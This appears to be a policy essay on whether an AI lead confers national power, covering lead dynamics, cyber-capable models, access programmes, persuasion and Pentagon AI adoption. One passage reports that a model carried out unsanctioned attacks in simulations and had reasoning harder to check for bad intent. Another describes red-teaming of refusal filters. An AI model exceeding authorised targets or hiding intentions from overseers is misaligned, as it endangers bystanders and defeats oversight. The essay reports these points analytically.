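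This roughly matches the slower of Aschenbrenner's schedules. He wrote that the models of 2026 and 2027 might be only early versions of an automated researcher, with the tenfold speed-up arriving by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. The evidence so far supports his claim that AI can do AI research, but it does not show whether each improvement speeds up the next.

The evidence on whether leads last is worse for the frontier view. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic investor pitch forecasting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up". By late 2026 no company had such a lead, and open Chinese models were still about half a year behind. The forecast was about the generations of models after 2026, though, so it could still come true.

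### A lead of four months

The dominance doctrine's claim that a small lead keeps growing may be true of the gap in capability, but it is not true of the lead in time.

Suppose one state is four months ahead of its rival in AI. Once a state's AI reaches a certain threshold, it triples the speed of that state's research. The leader reaches the threshold in month 0 and the rival in month 4. The table shows how far each side is past the threshold, in months of progress at the old pace.

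| Month | Leader | Rival | Gap in capability | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 8 | 4 months |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 4 months |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 4 months |
| 12 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 4 months |

For four months only the leader has automated researchers, and its lead in capability grows from four months of progress at the old pace to twelve. Then the rival speeds up as well and the gap stops growing. The rival still reaches each level four months after the leader, because it now makes twelve months of progress at the old pace in four months.

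The calendar lead also stays at four months if research speeds up tenfold instead of threefold, although the gap grows to 40 months of progress at the old pace. Even if research keeps accelerating, the rival repeats the leader's progress four months later, as long as each side's speed depends only on how good its own AI is. This runaway acceleration, which writers on AI call an intelligence explosion, therefore does not by itself lengthen the lead *L* in the earlier inequality. To claim that *L* will grow, the frontier side must also argue that the rival will speed up less than the leader.

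The first state with superintelligence might dominate the rest, mainly because of its chips. If it has more of them than a rival, automation might triple its rate of AI progress but only double the rival's. The rival would then take until month 22 to reach the level the leading state reached in month 12. In that case, the leading state's stock of chips would matter more than its head start.

A leader could lose its advantage by pausing for safety. Aschenbrenner writes that the leader might have to delay six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. With that delay, a leader that started four months ahead would end up two months behind a rival that did not stop.

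Whether a four-month lead is enough depends on *d₁*, the time the leader takes to convert its model into power. If it needs three months, it can act while the rival's AI is still below the threshold. If it needs two years, the rival will have had automated researchers for 20 months when the leader's new weapons arrive, and could have used them to design defences, search its own networks for weaknesses and start on weapons too. If both sides converted at the same speed, the leader would still field its weapons four months earlier, which could be a serious advantage in a war. To dominate completely, it would need either a *d₁* shorter than its lead or the ability to defeat, within four months, an opponent that also has very capable AI.

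### Factories, tests and crews

Most of the doubts about such an advantage concern *d₁*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, drawing on Ding and Dafoe's work, describe the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics may prevent a state from making them fast enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who add that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement, production and integration into practice. The two papers share two authors, so they are not independent. The software explosion could be fast because it needs no factories, whereas most weapons have to be manufactured.

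The Gulf War supports this objection more than it supports Aschenbrenner's argument. The coalition had built and tested its weapons over many years, and its crews had trained with them. It still took more than five months to bring its forces to the region and prepare them, and it bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground war began.

The frontier side's best answer is that AI would itself shorten the time needed to turn an AI lead into military power. It could design weapons, simulate tests, plan production lines and write the manuals, and autonomous weapons need fewer trained crews. Much of the delay in military programmes comes from paperwork and software, which AI may do very quickly. But the physical work also takes time. If a drone programme takes 36 months, with 24 spent on design, code and approvals and 12 on building tools, flying tests and production, an AI that did all the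 desk work instantly would cut it to 12 months. That is still three times as long as a four-month lead. To finish within the lead, the AI would also have to speed up the physical work more than threefold.

Robot factories are meant to do that, but the first ones would take time to build, and Aschenbrenner's growth rates support the industrial argument less than they seem to. Suppose that the economy of a state with superintelligence grows by 50 per cent a year and that its rival follows the same path four months later. The leader's output is then about 14 per cent larger than the rival's. With a lead of two years, its output is 2.25 times as large. The industrial argument is therefore good for leads of years but weak for leads of months. Hacking needs no factories, which is why it matters so much to the claim that a lead of months would be enough.

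### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrents make dominance harder still, because the leading state has to prevent retaliation as well as win battles. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a deterrent and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. An attacker has to find nearly all of a nuclear state's submarines, launchers and bombers at about the same time, and it cannot rehearse on the real target. A single missed submarine could destroy several cities. The defender can also use AI to hide its weapons, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI may make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects.

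Rendall and colleagues do not think this settles the matter. They write that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Nobody can rule out a method that nobody has thought of. But the leading state's generals would have to trust such a method with their country's survival, based on advice from a machine they had owned for a few months. A government could reasonably hesitate even if the advice were correct.

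These doubts do not make the situation safe, because a state that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might use it early in a crisis, or attack the rival's AI project before that happened. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, but they think war would be more likely once an intelligence explosion is visible.

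### Stolen models and short leads

A rival can also catch up by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which only the highest level protects against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies generally reach levels two to three and are very unlikely to reach four or five with a few months of fixes. In the four-month example, a rival that stole the leader's threshold model in month 1 and had the chips to use it would cut its lag from four months to one.

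Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger of theft. He thinks that the key ideas behind a leading model could be explained in a one-hour call, and that a thief who took the model itself could start its own intelligence explosion at once. He still thinks a lead is valuable, so he argues for locking down the companies and eventually for a state project. His conclusion therefore depends on better security, because if the companies stay as easy to rob as he says, nobody will keep a lead long enough to dominate the others.

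Even without theft, leads may be short because following is easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so each step takes more resources for the leader than for a follower who can learn from the leader's models. They also question whether any single step would be decisive. If AI advances through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, level 30 might dominate level 15 without dominating level 29. A short lead covers more levels once research accelerates, as the table shows, but the follower also advances faster, and it loses only if it stays far behind for long enough.

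### What a lead is for

Aschenbrenner also thinks a long lead would help make AI safe. A state two years ahead could use some of that time for research into controlling its systems, while one only two months ahead would race on without pausing. He regards a treaty as fanciful because a state that secretly broke it could gain a huge advantage in a few months. He argues that the United States should instead win clearly and then offer China a deal, with non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

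Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes a lot. China would have to let itself fall irreversibly behind without attacking, and then either accept American terms or lose a war without inflicting more damage than Washington could bear. The American government would have to care about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States, and dictatorship is the outcome Aschenbrenner fears from China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a problem for the frontier view in general. A state has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI, and a rapid intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely.

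Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows why governments might race anyway. His model can be reduced to a few symbols. Let *V* be the value of coming first, *S* the value of coming second, *I* the cost of deploying, *p* the chance that deployment causes a catastrophe, and *D* what the catastrophe would cost each side. The first state can expect (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*. If its rival will deploy in any case, a state that waits can expect (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*. The gain from going first is the difference,

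(1 − *p*)(*V* − *S*) − *I*,

and *D* has dropped out. However terrible the catastrophe, it does not affect the choice, because both sides suffer it whoever causes it.

Suppose *V* = 100, *I* = 5, *D* = 1,000 and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If coming second is worth nothing, going first has an expected value of −125 and waiting has one of −200, so a rational government deploys a system that it expects to do more harm than good. Tan calls this the "suicide region". If coming second is worth 95, waiting has an expected value of −124, which is slightly better than going first.

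Tan assumes that coming second is worth about zero, which is the frontier view in its strongest form. He also assumes the race has already begun, so one state's restraint would not lead the other to hold back. He contrasts his result with a RAND model of the stage before a race starts, when both sides can hold back if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the United States and China were in such a race when they wrote, and Rendall and colleagues do not think China seemed determined to race in 2026. If they are right, a government that tells its rival the loser will be left with nothing may cause the race it claims is already under way.

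## Cyber-capable models of 2026 and other routes to power that bypass the armed forces

Hacking is the best case for the view that AI power comes from frontier developers and their chips, because it needs no factories and few soldiers. Until 2026 that case rested mostly on forecasts. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too powerful for general release. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for users it had vetted. Both are general-purpose models. A model that is very good at writing and repairing software will also be good at finding flaws in other people's code. A state can therefore gain a new means of attack from a company's product launch, without a weapons programme.

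### What the tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with weaknesses that its experts have planted. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to full control, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Others soon caught up, as Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and OpenAI report:

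| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | Shah, quoting AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | OpenAI |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score 2 and 3, but the table shows that Anthropic did not have this ability to itself for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range within weeks of Mythos Preview, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so the United States kept its lead.

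AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial site, where computers control machinery. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test didn't show what it could do with the machinery. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 a year, and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

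AISI's posts up to late October 2026 gave no range result for Astra. The evidence on Astra comes from OpenAI and Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI's cooperation. The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous abilities, is "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that it had.

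OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct test. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system's core in less than 12 hours.

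Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its own tests, OpenAI provided the targets' source code and let Astra run up to 64 helper agents, which explains some of the apparent conflict between these results and OpenAI's rating. Together, the tests suggest that Astra can defeat much ordinary protection and some strong protection, but that the best-protected systems still withstood its attacks in late summer 2026.

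### Why hacking needs little reorganisation

In Michael Horowitz's terms, a cyber-capable model costs its developer a lot of money but requires little organisational capital from the state. An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks already employs hackers, works on computers and has legal authority for its operations. It can add a model to existing jobs, as American bomber crews did with the atomic bomb. An agency might start using a new model within weeks, compared with 36 months for the drone programme in an earlier example, although agencies do not publish such figures.

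More computing power also directly increases a state's capacity for cyberattacks. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. A state with more chips could run longer attempts, and more of them at once.

These are good reasons to expect a very short *d₁*, but the ranges make hacking look easier than it is. Each attack starts with the attacker already inside the network. AISI's ranges also have no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

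A small calculation shows how much the missing alarms could matter. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders catch it with probability *c* and then shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

*p* / (*p* + *c*).

On the ranges, defenders catch no attempts (*c* is zero), so a model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts will eventually get in. If defenders caught 60 per cent of attempts, its chance of ever getting in would fall to one in three. On Irregular's smaller tasks, Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but about the same at evading detection, where it succeeded 52 per cent of the time against Sol's 51 per cent.

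### Defenders have the models too

A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody fixes it. OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers, and any fix they publish protects Chinese users as well as American ones. A government that kept such flaws for its own attacks would leave its own hospitals and banks exposed. The state with the best model therefore cannot get the full benefit in attack and defence at the same time.

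Defenders' main advantage is a head start. AISI found that two recent open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI says this result does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in hacking ability, made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

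Suppose friendly defenders get a new model in month 0, and anyone can download an equally good one in month 6. A bank that uses the new model to find and fix its weaknesses within a month finishes long before most attackers have the tool. A small water company that needs ten months is exposed from month 6 to month 10. The fielding view therefore still applies to defenders. An attacker may need almost no organisation, but a defender has to install updates on thousands of old machines, some of which it cannot switch off.

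*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a joint post by Britain's science ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how a government unit is exploring the use of frontier models to defend public bodies, because synthetic tests reveal only a limited amount about real networks.

### From a break-in to a political result

Breaking into a network rarely achieves a political aim by itself. The attacker also has to choose a target whose loss would change another government's mind, learn how it works, decide when to strike, and tell the other side what would make the attack stop. Threatening an attack is difficult because naming the target gives its owner a chance to secure it. In December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine and the United States linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, and the attack won Moscow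 no visible concession.

A defender of the frontier view can answer that the Ukrainian attack took skilled people months to prepare, and that a state with a good model could prepare a hundred at once. OpenAI plans for cases in which its model helps someone disrupt industrial control systems or cause multibillion-dollar damage in international finance. A hundred simultaneous power cuts would be a disaster and might paralyse a country in the first days of a war. Hacking on this scale would greatly help an army, but people would repair the networks within days or weeks, and the attacker would need forces ready to use that time to gain anything lasting.

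A state that used a model to disable an air-defence network would also have to trust it not to attack other targets, such as a neutral country's hospitals. OpenAI found that Astra kept to its authorised limits far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI reported on 28 September that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two used different tests, and a commander would want to know which one more closely resembled the planned operation. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) adds that Astra's reasoning is harder to check for bad intentions than its predecessor's, which OpenAI's own system card also documents.

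### Who received the models

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview with Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme, and did not offer the model to the public. OpenAI sold Astra to the public but made it refuse most dangerous requests. Users who need fuller access can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which has two levels, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. Applicants must provide extensive personal information, and OpenAI restricts access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions".

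Access makes a large difference to what the model will do. OpenAI's system card compares the ordinary Astra with the Daybreak Blue version:

| Task | Ordinary Astra | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a flaw is real by exploiting it | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Authorised practice attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Customers who pay for the same model can therefore get very different capabilities. Even Daybreak Blue fully completes only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of advanced hacking requests, so OpenAI also withholds much of Astra's hacking ability from its trusted defenders.

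These limits matter only if they hold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of deliberately tricky requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up the refusals with further filters, and four outside firms that tried to get past the whole system found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. This is encouraging but not proof that the limits will hold, because a foreign intelligence service would have more time and money than these firms.

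*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, lists the American government among Astra's first testers. OpenAI has also promised a billion dollars of subsidised access, training and support for organisations that run essential services, in the United States and abroad. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* names water, electricity, local government and banking, and announces a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps American state and local governments to defend their networks. The billion dollars is meant to speed up slow defenders like the one in the water-company example.

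### Is refusing access a form of power?

America's allies depend on these companies. Britain may have the world's best public-sector testers of dangerous models, but the models its government is trying out for network defence, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, are American. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary", so either company could end it. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, is based in London, but Google owns it. NATO would be in the same position if it relied on Daybreak to defend its networks, because an American company could change the terms and the American government could press it to do so.

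With access in month 0, the water company was exposed for four months. If OpenAI refuses access, the company has to wait until month 6 for the open model, which attackers get on the same day. Its repairs take ten months, so it is exposed until month 16. The bank, which was safe before, is exposed for a month. A refused ally eventually gets an equally good model, but it loses its head start, and it would lose it again with each new generation of models.

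So granting access is a form of power, though a limited one. An ally that loses access keeps the repairs it has already made. It can also turn to open models, many of them Chinese, which Washington would not like. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found in July that one of these, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models at hacking, so it is a weaker but still usable substitute. Refusing access also does little to China, which never expected to get it, so the leverage is mostly over allies.

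It is also unclear who holds this power. OpenAI decides who gets access to Daybreak and has commercial reasons to grant it. The blog post argues that the American government has moved from cutting off access to picking winners, and it reports that officials helped write the rules for access to the biology skills of a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1. If that is right, the government is beginning to share decisions about access. But officials disagree about Anthropic. On 1 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic", and two days later the Pentagon, which had excluded the company from defence work, still called it a supply chain risk. A foreign government trying to keep its access would have struggled to know whose approval it needed.

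### Economic growth

AI could also raise a state's power by increasing output across the economy, the route that Jeffrey Ding emphasises. A government can tax the extra output to pay for ships, research and foreign aid, even if its armed forces change nothing.

At ordinary growth rates, a short lead in models adds even less than at the rates Aschenbrenner forecasts. Suppose AI raises a country's growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year. After ten years its economy is about 21 per cent larger than it would have been. But if a rival gets the same boost seven months later, the lead adds only about 1 per cent to the size of the country's economy relative to the rival's.

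*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, estimates that the United States has more than five million AI chips. Running the most sophisticated models, these could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Yet the paper finds that nobody has turned this output into a qualitative change in the foundations of national power. Either the models were not capable enough in February 2026, or people had not yet found the right ways to use them, as happened with the first electric motors in factories. An AI company has an interest in claiming more, which makes this finding somewhat more credible. The paper treats the link between a country's computing power and its growth as an open question.

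### Weapons-relevant science

Scientific research might be a faster route to power. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States would not yet have sent the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines on its first deployment, and detection science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected without AI at the end of that submarine's life. Nuclear deterrence at sea depends on hiding, so a state that could find the submarines would have changed the balance of power without a larger army or navy.

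*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written largely at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives some evidence for the argument. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that pace the field would have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, only in the 2070s. AI has also found nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken 160 years at the old method's rate of about 2,500 a year, though most of these materials so far exist only as predictions.

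The same paper explains why AI might do this for military problems. Half a dozen experts might need a year and a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. An AI system can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents each, ideas are worth trying even if each is a million times less likely to succeed than the experts' idea.

The calculation holds only where a quick test shows whether an idea works. A computer can check in moments whether a method breaks a code, but somebody has to build a submarine sensor and test it at sea to learn whether it works. Protein prediction was also unusually suited to AI because researchers had spent decades collecting structures to learn from. If building and sea trials take up a fifth of the research time, AI that does everything else instantly makes the research five times as fast, which is half the speedup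 the scenario assumes.

As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warn that a country that made one would keep it secret. Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so their judgements are not independent.

Even a successful sensor would not entirely bypass the armed forces, since a navy has to install it and act on what it finds. In the OpenAI paper, Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, says that AI's military effect depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and that a force that cannot absorb the technology will not benefit from it. The route may be more dangerous for the defender, because its main weapons take years to replace. Work on the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a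 nuclear warhead typically take ten years. A country that relies on such long-lived weapons could lose its security to a rival with a good laboratory and a small fleet, and the United States has more of these weapons than almost any other country.

### Persuasion

A state could also try to change what people in other countries want. A model can talk individually with millions of people, in their own languages and at very low cost. If enough voters came to oppose an alliance or a war, their government might give way without any use of force. A ruler could use the same method at home, and some experts OpenAI interviewed worry about governments manipulating their own people into supporting a war.

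Generous and colleagues cite a Swiss experiment in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and note that a much smaller shift would be enough to decide some elections. But the experiment took place on a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their opinions, which most voters do not do. The effect of a single conversation may also wear off by polling day, so 15 per cent is probably close to an upper limit for ordinary political messages.

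A lead at the frontier may matter less in persuasion than in hacking. In large AISI experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, special training and good instructions increased models' persuasiveness more than additional size did, so a country with a middling open model could match much of this persuasiveness. China blocks many foreign websites and services, whereas Americans and Europeans often talk to strangers online. Democracies with the best models could therefore lose more from AI persuasion than they gain.

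The Swiss researchers told the forum's members only afterwards that they had been talking to a machine. The public argument that followed was about research ethics. As Generous and colleagues point out, almost no one discussed the possibility that better-funded groups were already doing the same thing and had no reason to admit it.

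## How long a frontier model takes to reach US forces: GenAI.mil and Project Maven

To gain more from AI than hacking or persuasion can offer, a state has to get models to its soldiers. In the earlier inequality, *d₁* is the time this takes. According to memos, audits and press reports, *d₁* in the United States was about seven months for a chatbot and about eight years for a targeting system, and is about twelve years for a large weapon.

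### Doubling times and delivery times

METR, an American research organisation, tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, give a model the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the most recent data. AISI's estimates for hacking tasks are close to this range. If the length doubles every *T* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

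2^(*t*/*T*).

These doubling times are a limited guide to military usefulness. They are based on tasks that models fail half the time, and a staff officer cannot leave a job to a model that unreliable. The test tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can score, while a targeting officer works with missing information and may never learn whether the answer was right. Long tasks are also expensive to write, so the tests have too few that are hard enough for the best models, and the newest measurements are the least certain. Doubling the task length also does not double the military value, since it may help a hacker a great deal and make no difference to an analyst who wants a report summarised.

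The usual measure of how long weapons take to reach US forces comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO counts the time from the start of a programme until some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, puts the average for the Pentagon's major programmes at just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that have reached this point took 11 years on average, and 17 that have not are expected to take 12.4.

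The true average is probably higher. GAO left out six programmes, most of them badly delayed, because they have not set a new date. Eight others postponed tests or production decisions in the past year but kept their final date, which GAO doubts they can meet. But the figure covers the costliest weapons, such as submarines, aircraft carriers and satellites, and a small drone takes far less time.

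### Why weapons take so long

Much of the delay comes from how the Pentagon decides what it wants and gets the money for it. Suppose an Army command decides in January 2026 that it needs a new vehicle to shoot down drone swarms.

1. The command's staff write down what the vehicle must do. Army headquarters has to approve this "requirement", and sometimes a board representing all the services does too.
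2. In the summer of 2026 the Army puts the vehicle into its five-year spending plan, which begins with fiscal year 2028.
3. The Secretary's staff revise the plan in the autumn, and the president sends Congress a budget, normally in February 2027.
4. Some congressional committees authorise the programme and others provide the money. Fiscal year 2028 begins on 1 October 2027. If Congress is late, as it often is, the Pentagon runs on stopgap funding, which generally doesn't allow new programmes.
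5. The Army signs a contract and fixes targets for cost, schedule and performance. Only then do the contractor's engineers start on the full design, followed by testing, production and training.

The money therefore arrives at least 21 months after the idea. In that time, the length of task that AI can handle doubles three to five times, so any AI software the staff described in January 2026 would be badly out of date before the contractor started work. GAO warns that weapons built to years-old requirements may be obsolete on delivery.

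The Pentagon also has to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need, according to Legis1's summary of another GAO report. Officials then have a reason to award large contracts and spend quickly, because otherwise the money may go to another programme. The new control system for the GPS satellites was in development for 13 years and cost more than $7 billion before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended in late 2025 that the Pentagon cancel it.

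The Pentagon has created faster routes. One gives programmes five years, but 18 of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with technology that was not ready. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full production within the five years. Software has its own route, which the Secretary made the preferred one in March 2025.

Most of this doesn't apply to frontier models, because the developer has already built them and the Pentagon only buys access. In the summer of 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. For a model, *d₁* consists mostly of security checks, negotiations and installation.

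### The thirty-day target

The Department of War (2026) set a target for that delay in its AI strategy of 9 January. Pete Hegseth told his Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy a model within thirty days, but Hegseth did not promise that every unit would have it by then. He also did not define "deployed", which could mean available on a website for unclassified work or on a secret network at a headquarters in the Pacific.

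The target is ambitious even on the loosest reading. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top secret work. At the doubling times above, 18 months is 2.5 to 4.5 doublings.

Hegseth also targeted the causes of such delays. Offices that refuse to share data have seven days to justify the refusal. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive Pentagon rules, but not the law. Seven projects, in areas including drone swarms, battle management and simulation, each had six months to give a first demonstration.

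The strategy combines the frontier and fielding views. Hegseth writes that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", though a strict believer in the fielding view would consider newer models unnecessary. But he also calls adoption rates a decisive variable and wants the services to redesign their work as if AI had existed when they first organised it. Factory owners did much the same when they gave each machine its own electric motor, and the change took them decades.

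### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, is a website through which the department's three million soldiers, civilians and contractors can use commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. Claude was never added, because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

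The length of the delay depends on which announcement you count from. *Supercharging Innovation at the War Department* (Student News Daily, 2026), which is not the strongest source, put Grok's launch before the end of January. DefenseScoop reported on 9 February that the Pentagon was adding ChatGPT.

| Counting from | Days until 31 August | Doublings, at seven months each | Doublings, at four months each |
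|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025: "soon" for both | 265 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 13 January 2026: Grok expected that month | 230 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 9 February 2026: ChatGPT announced | 203 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| The thirty-day target, for comparison | 30 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

While Pentagon staff waited for ChatGPT, the length of task that the best models could complete grew by a factor of two to three. Over a thirty-day wait, it would have grown by 10 to 20 per cent.

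The users mainly lost seven months of practice with OpenAI's products, since OpenAI could install a newer model in August than the one it offered in February. For the same reason, the delay does not strictly test Hegseth's target, which runs from the release of a particular model. Now that the slow work of connecting OpenAI is done, the Pentagon could still meet the target for the next version of ChatGPT.

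Most of the delay seems to have come from security. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports months of security testing. ChatGPT and Grok passed at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, but Hegseth wanted the best models at every classification level. The seven months therefore covered only the easier part, approval for unclassified use.

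American staff waited 6.7 months for ChatGPT. If a Chinese force uses an open model six months behind the best American one, a delay of that length uses up roughly the whole American lead. It does not by itself put the United States behind, because the Chinese force would be first only if it put its model into use within about three weeks of its release.

The longer both sides' weapons programmes take, the smaller the percentage difference in speed needed to cancel a six-month lead in models. If an American weapon takes twelve years and a rival's takes eleven, the rival gains a year, which is twice that lead.

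Twelve years is too long to express meaningfully in doublings. If a model can do a one-hour task today and task length doubles every seven months, its successor twelve years later could do a task of about 1.6 million hours, or roughly 800 years of one person's work. With a doubling every four months, the figure is 69 billion hours, or more than 30 million years of work. The two estimates differ by a factor of over 40,000, and nobody could check either of them. METR's trend goes back only to 2019, so it has never covered twelve years. The Navy can also load new software into an old submarine, so the submarine isn't limited to the AI available when its design began. Hegseth's strategy calls for systems with replaceable parts for this reason.

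### Two million users

The Pentagon prefers to cite the number of people who use GenAI.mil as evidence of progress. In June 2026 the Department of War said that more than 1.6 million had used it in its first six months. The total was almost 1.7 million in July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and in September more than 2 million people used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Two million is about two thirds of the people with access, while Stanford's adoption figure for Americans is 28 per cent.

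These numbers are not directly comparable because the June figure counts everyone who had ever used the site, while the September figure covers a single week. If that week was typical, regular use grew very fast over the summer, but a new product or an order to try it may have raised use that week.

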